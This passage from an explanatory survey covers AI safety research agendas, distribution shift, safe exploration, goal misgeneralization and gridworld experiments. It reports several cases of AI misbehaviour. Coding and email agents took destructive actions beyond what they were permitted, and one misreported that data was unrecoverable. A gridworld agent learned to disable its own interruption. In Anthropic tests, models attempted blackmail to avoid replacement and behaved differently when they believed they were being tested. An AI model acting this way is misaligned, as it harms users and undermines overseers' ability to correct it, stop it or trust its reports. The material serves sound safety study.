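o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure, which is Chow's rule with $c = 0.25$.

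In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, and a model that never answered would score zero. Only three models in the first round scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 out of 100.

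## What the AI safety agendas took from this work and what it left unanswered

In 2015 and 2016, three groups of researchers published lists of problems they thought people should solve before relying on more capable AI systems. All three drew on the earlier work on exploration and distribution shift, and each found something missing from it.

### What the agendas said

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered the widest range of topics, from labour markets to autonomous weapons. Their article grew out of a 2015 conference, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. They described a safety proof as a statement that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumptions are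 false, as when a helicopter certified in calm weather flies into a storm. It can also do harm if the requirements are wrong, since a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can keep dumping its dirt and picking it up again.

Russell and colleagues called the settings of most learning guarantees "somewhat unrealistic". The theorems mostly assumed either independent examples from one fixed distribution or a single agent that observes the full state, and even then they required prohibitively large samples. The researchers also asked how a learned version of a human concept would behave in radically new contexts, and found little work on this.

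Amodei and colleagues reviewed the earlier methods in more detail and mostly wanted researchers to adapt them. Nobody had yet tested risk-sensitive objectives with deep neural networks, though Amodei and colleagues thought some of them should work in principle. They also suggested asking a person to approve risky actions, but an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to keep up.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raised deeper doubts about the work on distribution shift. It called covariate shift an untestable assumption and noted that many methods also need a family of models that contains the true one. Even a learner that considers every possible computer program may not meet this requirement, because with finite data it can choose only among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

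"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also noted that some methods detect when a model faces inputs it may not handle well, while others, such as reachability analysis, supply a cautious policy to fall back on. It reported no known system in which the detector triggers the cautious policy. This overlooks PI-SRL, which in 2012 handed control to a baseline policy whenever a state looked unfamiliar. But PI-SRL measured familiarity by the distance between short lists of numbers, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar accent.

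In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered far more capable systems. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI. They framed the problem as how a system can recognise when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. They illustrated it with an old story about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. The story is probably a legend, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier learned to tell insects apart by the size of the bubbles on their microscope slides, because his team had made the slides for each type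 on a different day.

Taylor and colleagues thought the underlying technical challenge was the same as in distribution shift, but found the existing tools too weak for it. Conformal prediction allows a fixed share of errors, such as 5%, when even one could be unacceptable. The KWIK framework, in which a learner must be right or answer "I don't know", came closest to what they wanted. But efficient KWIK learners existed only for simple sets of rules, and they required the true rule to be in the set. One attempt to drop that requirement could need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

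### The case that the problems were already known

One response to these agendas is that they renamed ordinary machine learning and engineering problems. A good deal of evidence supports this. Hans and colleagues used "safe exploration" in a paper title in 2008, and a book on dataset shift came out in 2009. Amodei and colleagues cited much of this work. They also mentioned an "impressive and successful" effort to formally verify the American aircraft collision avoidance system, which was not a new kind of research.

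The gap the agendas described between the old methods and deep networks also began to close quickly. Achiam and colleagues trained deep networks under cost limits in 2017. Researchers have since used the Lagrangian method for constrained problems and a close relative of the imitation algorithm DAgger to train language models. If the main obstacle was that nobody had tried the old methods on deep networks, ordinary research was enough to remove it.

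Accident reports give a different reason to treat safety as engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda with real failures. Its examples of unsafe exploration are two fatal crashes of cars whose makers were gathering data on public roads.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board said Uber's managers could review recordings of their drivers but "rarely did so", and it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

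In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment but did not. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as a cause and found that monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel was not an effective way to keep the driver engaged.

In both cases the car encountered something it could not recognise, as research on distribution shift would predict, and a person was supposed to step in. Raji and Dobbe conclude that accidents come from whole systems of people, companies and machines. They want researchers to study mistakes in engineering practice, derive safety problems from real cases, and involve the people who may be harmed. The pedestrian in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test, and a limit on expected cost does not distinguish risks to the developer from risks to a passer-by.

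Their third case shows how a technical problem can start with an organisation's choice of data. IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws kept it from using patient records. In 2018, regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. In dataset shift terms, the rule linking patients to treatments had changed, and the system had almost no data on the new rule.

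Three chosen cases can't show how often organisations are to blame, and a car that detected its own uncertainty might have given either driver time to react. But the drivers were already the fallback that many technical proposals rely on, and they failed. Dobbe (2025) returned to the systems view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

### The case that the old guarantees do not carry over

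The opposing view is that the problems are old but the old solutions do not extend to the systems that prompted the agendas. The sample sizes alone are a serious obstacle. The proof for R-max needed billions of trials of each action even for the three-state toy helicopter. An office-cleaning robot faces far more situations, and its owner will not tolerate many trials of dangerous actions such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

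Taylor and colleagues also set a higher standard, wanting guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some initial period. An error rate of 0.1% would not meet it, because an agent that makes 1,000 important decisions a day would still make about one mistake a day.

Using a system can also change the data it receives. In the tank example, the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they learn that the classifier is in use, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Guarantees that assume a fixed distribution then no longer apply.

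Taylor and colleagues add that a safety method should not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or strategy. A backup controller protects a learning agent only if the agent can't switch it off. That was a safe assumption for a quadrotor learning two numbers, but it is doubtful for an agent that can write and run programs.

### What each method needs from outside

The dispute is easier to settle one method at a time, so the table lists what someone must supply for each guarantee to hold. A general-purpose agent here means one that does many kinds of tasks for its users, in settings its developers did not list beforehand.

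| Methods | What they guarantee | What someone must supply | Does a general-purpose agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive and robust objectives | A good return in bad outcomes, or under the worst model considered | A reward that includes the harm, and a set of models that contains the true one | Rarely |
| Limits on a separate cost | An expected cost within the limit | A danger signal that the agent can measure | For countable harms, such as money spent |
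| Recoverable exploration | A high probability of getting back | Knowledge of which steps are reversible, or a trusted backup policy | Where saved copies exist |
| Certified safe regions | A high probability of never leaving the safe set | A safe start and a bounded model error | A safe start, often; a bound, almost never |
| Learning from a teacher | Performance close to the teacher's | A teacher who can judge the states the agent reaches | For tasks that people can do and check |
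| Tests before a change of policy | A small chance that the new policy is worse on average | Many logged runs from an environment that stays the same | For narrow tasks that recur often |
| Importance weighting | An unbiased estimate of error on new inputs | Unlabelled test data, overlap with the old data and a fixed rule | Seldom before it is in use |
| Domain adaptation | A limit on error in the new setting | Unlabelled test data, and one rule that works in both settings | Nobody can check the second without labels |
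| Abstention | Few errors among the answers given | Test data like the old data, or a list of rules that includes the true one | Not in unfamiliar settings |

For open-ended use, the last column mostly supports the sceptics. But several entries depend on how people deploy the agent rather than how capable it is. A company can cap an agent's spending, or make its mistakes recoverable by giving it a copy of a database instead of the original. The older methods then apply to the restricted part of the task.

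Present-day agents also have more outside knowledge than the earlier ones, and García and Fernández observed that an agent can't avoid its first disaster without such knowledge. A simulated Mars rover had only a rough height map, whereas a language model has read about databases, medicines and traffic, and can often describe the danger of an action before taking it. This makes safe exploration easier in practice, but none of the theorems in the table can use such knowledge until someone turns it into a cost function, a prior or a bound.

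Liu and colleagues matched the two fields differently in their 2025 review. They sorted distribution shifts by cause into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. They then linked these to four safety goals: security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which they mean wider access to AI research. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also helps achieve the safety goal. In others, the two problems have matching definitions, so methods for either one can be applied to the other.

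Data pruning fits the definition of distribution shift. It selects a small part of a dataset so that researchers with little computing power can train a model that still works on data like the full dataset. The selected part is the training distribution and the full dataset is the test distribution, so methods for covariate shift may help. This connection is useful, but it has little to do with accidents, and none of the four goals concerns irreversible harm during learning. Spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but change afterwards, are closer to the agendas' concerns because one misled the tank classifier.

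### Standard agents in small worlds

Amodei and colleagues had asked for a set of toy environments with different kinds of pitfalls. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built eight, each on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. They trained two standard deep learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each environment.

In the test of safe exploration, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island without touching the water. At every step it observes its distance from the nearest water, which provides the danger signal needed to apply a cost limit. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm could use a signal separate from the reward. The signal was informative, because each move changes the distance by at most 1, so a robot two or more squares from the water can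 move in any direction without getting wet.

In the distribution shift test, a bridge crosses a lake of lava and moves up or down by one square after training. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1, so an agent that crossed in ten steps would score about 40. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it pushed against the same wall until its 100 steps ran out. The agents could see the whole grid, including the bridge.

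These scores show that standard deep reinforcement learning did not solve the problems on its own. They are not evidence against the older methods, which Leike and colleagues did not test. In another of the worlds, drinking whisky makes the agent choose 90% of its actions at random. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its usual Q-learning update. With a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the whisky, repeating the older result in which Sarsa kept away from the cliff edge.

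Another result supports the worry about backup controllers. In the experiment, an agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped, but it can first step on a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to use the button because this raised its expected reward, while Rainbow did not learn to use it.

Leike and colleagues suggested giving robustness problems, such as avoiding lava and water, a lower priority than faulty reward functions, because a more robust agent would earn more reward and so has an incentive to improve. This holds only while the agent can still learn from its rewards. A robot that breaks in the water can't learn from the mistake, and many systems stop learning before anyone uses them.

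Researchers still use these small worlds. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the distribution shift problem on six-by-six and seven-by-seven grids, with a shield that replaces unsafe actions. The agent first trains with an ordinary algorithm and an exploration rate of 0.5, and loses 50 points for each collision. Training this way is harmless in simulation but would rarely be acceptable on a real robot.

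### The right skills and the wrong goal

The agents in the lava world lost their competence when the bridge moved. An agent can also stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning.

The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the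 agent had learned to go right, which earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

They checked this by making the wall at the end of some levels passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so the agent's two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

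In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a simple program that moves right at random heights. They also tested a method owned by Aligned AI, the company where some of them worked. The method compares unlabelled images from 50 test levels with the training data and produces two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end.

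| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| New method, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| New method, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.70% |

The standard agent outperformed the program by only 3.63 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute even this small lead to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. A single answer from a person helped considerably, as Taylor and colleagues would have expected, because it settled which of the two rules that fit the training data was intended. The method is proprietary, so others can't easily check it. It also involved 100,000 more training steps on the kind of level used in the test, which the standard agent didn't get.

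A simpler remedy is more varied training data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fits the older theory. If no training level has a coin in the middle, no weighting of the examples can reveal the mistake, but 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels in which running past the coin loses the reward. However, the designer has to know that the coin's position matters. In a maze task, the training data did not show whether colour or shape mattered, and agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

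*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By its definition, a system misgeneralises its goal if its behaviour in a new setting fits some task other than the intended one, even though it could do the intended task with little further training. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which the model got the values of two unknowns from a user and then did a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before answering.

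In another example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random moves would have, even though it could observe its negative rewards the whole time.

Their example closest to safe exploration is an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience did not distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". The agent's own improvement then caused a distribution shift. Once skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

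Shah and colleagues designed many of these examples to produce the failure, and they say the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

### Whether the adaptation bound already covers it

The three-term bound from domain adaptation is the sum of a rule's error in the old setting, half the divergence, and $\lambda$, the lowest combined error of any single rule. It seems general enough to cover CoinRun if we treat a policy as a rule that picks a direction for each screen and count a choice as wrong when it differs from what an agent heading for the coin would do.

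"Head for the coin" and "head right" agree on every training screen, so both have a training error of zero. Suppose they disagree on 30% of the test screens. Heading for the coin is correct in both settings, so $\lambda$ is zero. Half the divergence is the largest change in disagreement between any two rules, which is at least 0.3. If no other pair of rules changes more, the bound for "head right" is

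$$0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3,$$

which is exactly its error rate. The bound therefore covers the failure, and an engineer could in principle get the warning from test screens alone, without any rewards. A KWIK learner with both rules on its list would notice the same disagreement and ask.

The bound is useless as a warning for realistic models. A large network can represent so many rules that some pair will disagree on almost any new set of screens, so the bound approaches 100% for harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. Shah and colleagues raise a similar objection to deferring to people whenever the rules that fit the training data disagree, since an agent that acts only when all the rules agree may be too cautious to do anything.

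The bound also assumes that the test screens are fixed, but an agent's choices determine which screens it sees next. An agent that heads right soon reaches the end of the level, and if the coin is behind it, every further step to the right is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent that kept jumping against the final wall with the coin in view. An agent's error rate on the screens it visits can therefore be far above 30%, for the same reason that small errors in imitation grow over a long task.

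Most importantly, the bound counts errors regardless of whether they serve a goal. A confused agent and one that competently follows a bad leader can have the same error rate, but only the second uses its abilities to reach outcomes that random mistakes would almost never produce. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this difference precise by comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions to what is in front of it. On a small grid, paths towards the wrong goal got a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while paths that mimicked a lost agent got 7%. However, they constructed the paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

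### Agents built on language models

Since 2025, language models that can use software have provided cases outside games. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the records could not be restored, but Lemkin restored them.

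The agent in this case broke a written prohibition and wrongly judged that its deletion was irreversible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This uses ordinary engineering to bound exploration, and it works whether or not the agent understands the danger.

A case from February 2026 is closer to distribution shift. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and the compressed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that safety checks that depend on a learned system may fail silently on unfamiliar data.

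Controlled tests measure how often models behave unsafely, but only in situations that researchers have designed to be risky. In 2025, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested five language models on over 350 tasks with real tools, such as web browsers, file systems and messaging. On tasks where unsafe behaviour was possible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safest of the five, behaved unsafely 51% of the time, and o3-mini, the least safe, did so 73% of the time.

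In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, each acting as an email agent in a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the agent few other options, so these figures don't estimate how often agents attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

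In a variation, Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's stated conclusion may not be what drives its behaviour, but the gap between these rates matters for every method that certifies a policy before use. Safe policy improvement assumes that a policy acts the same way in the test as it will afterwards, which was true of a rule for choosing advertisements. If an agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, good test results may not carry over to its ordinary work, even if nothing else about the environment changes.
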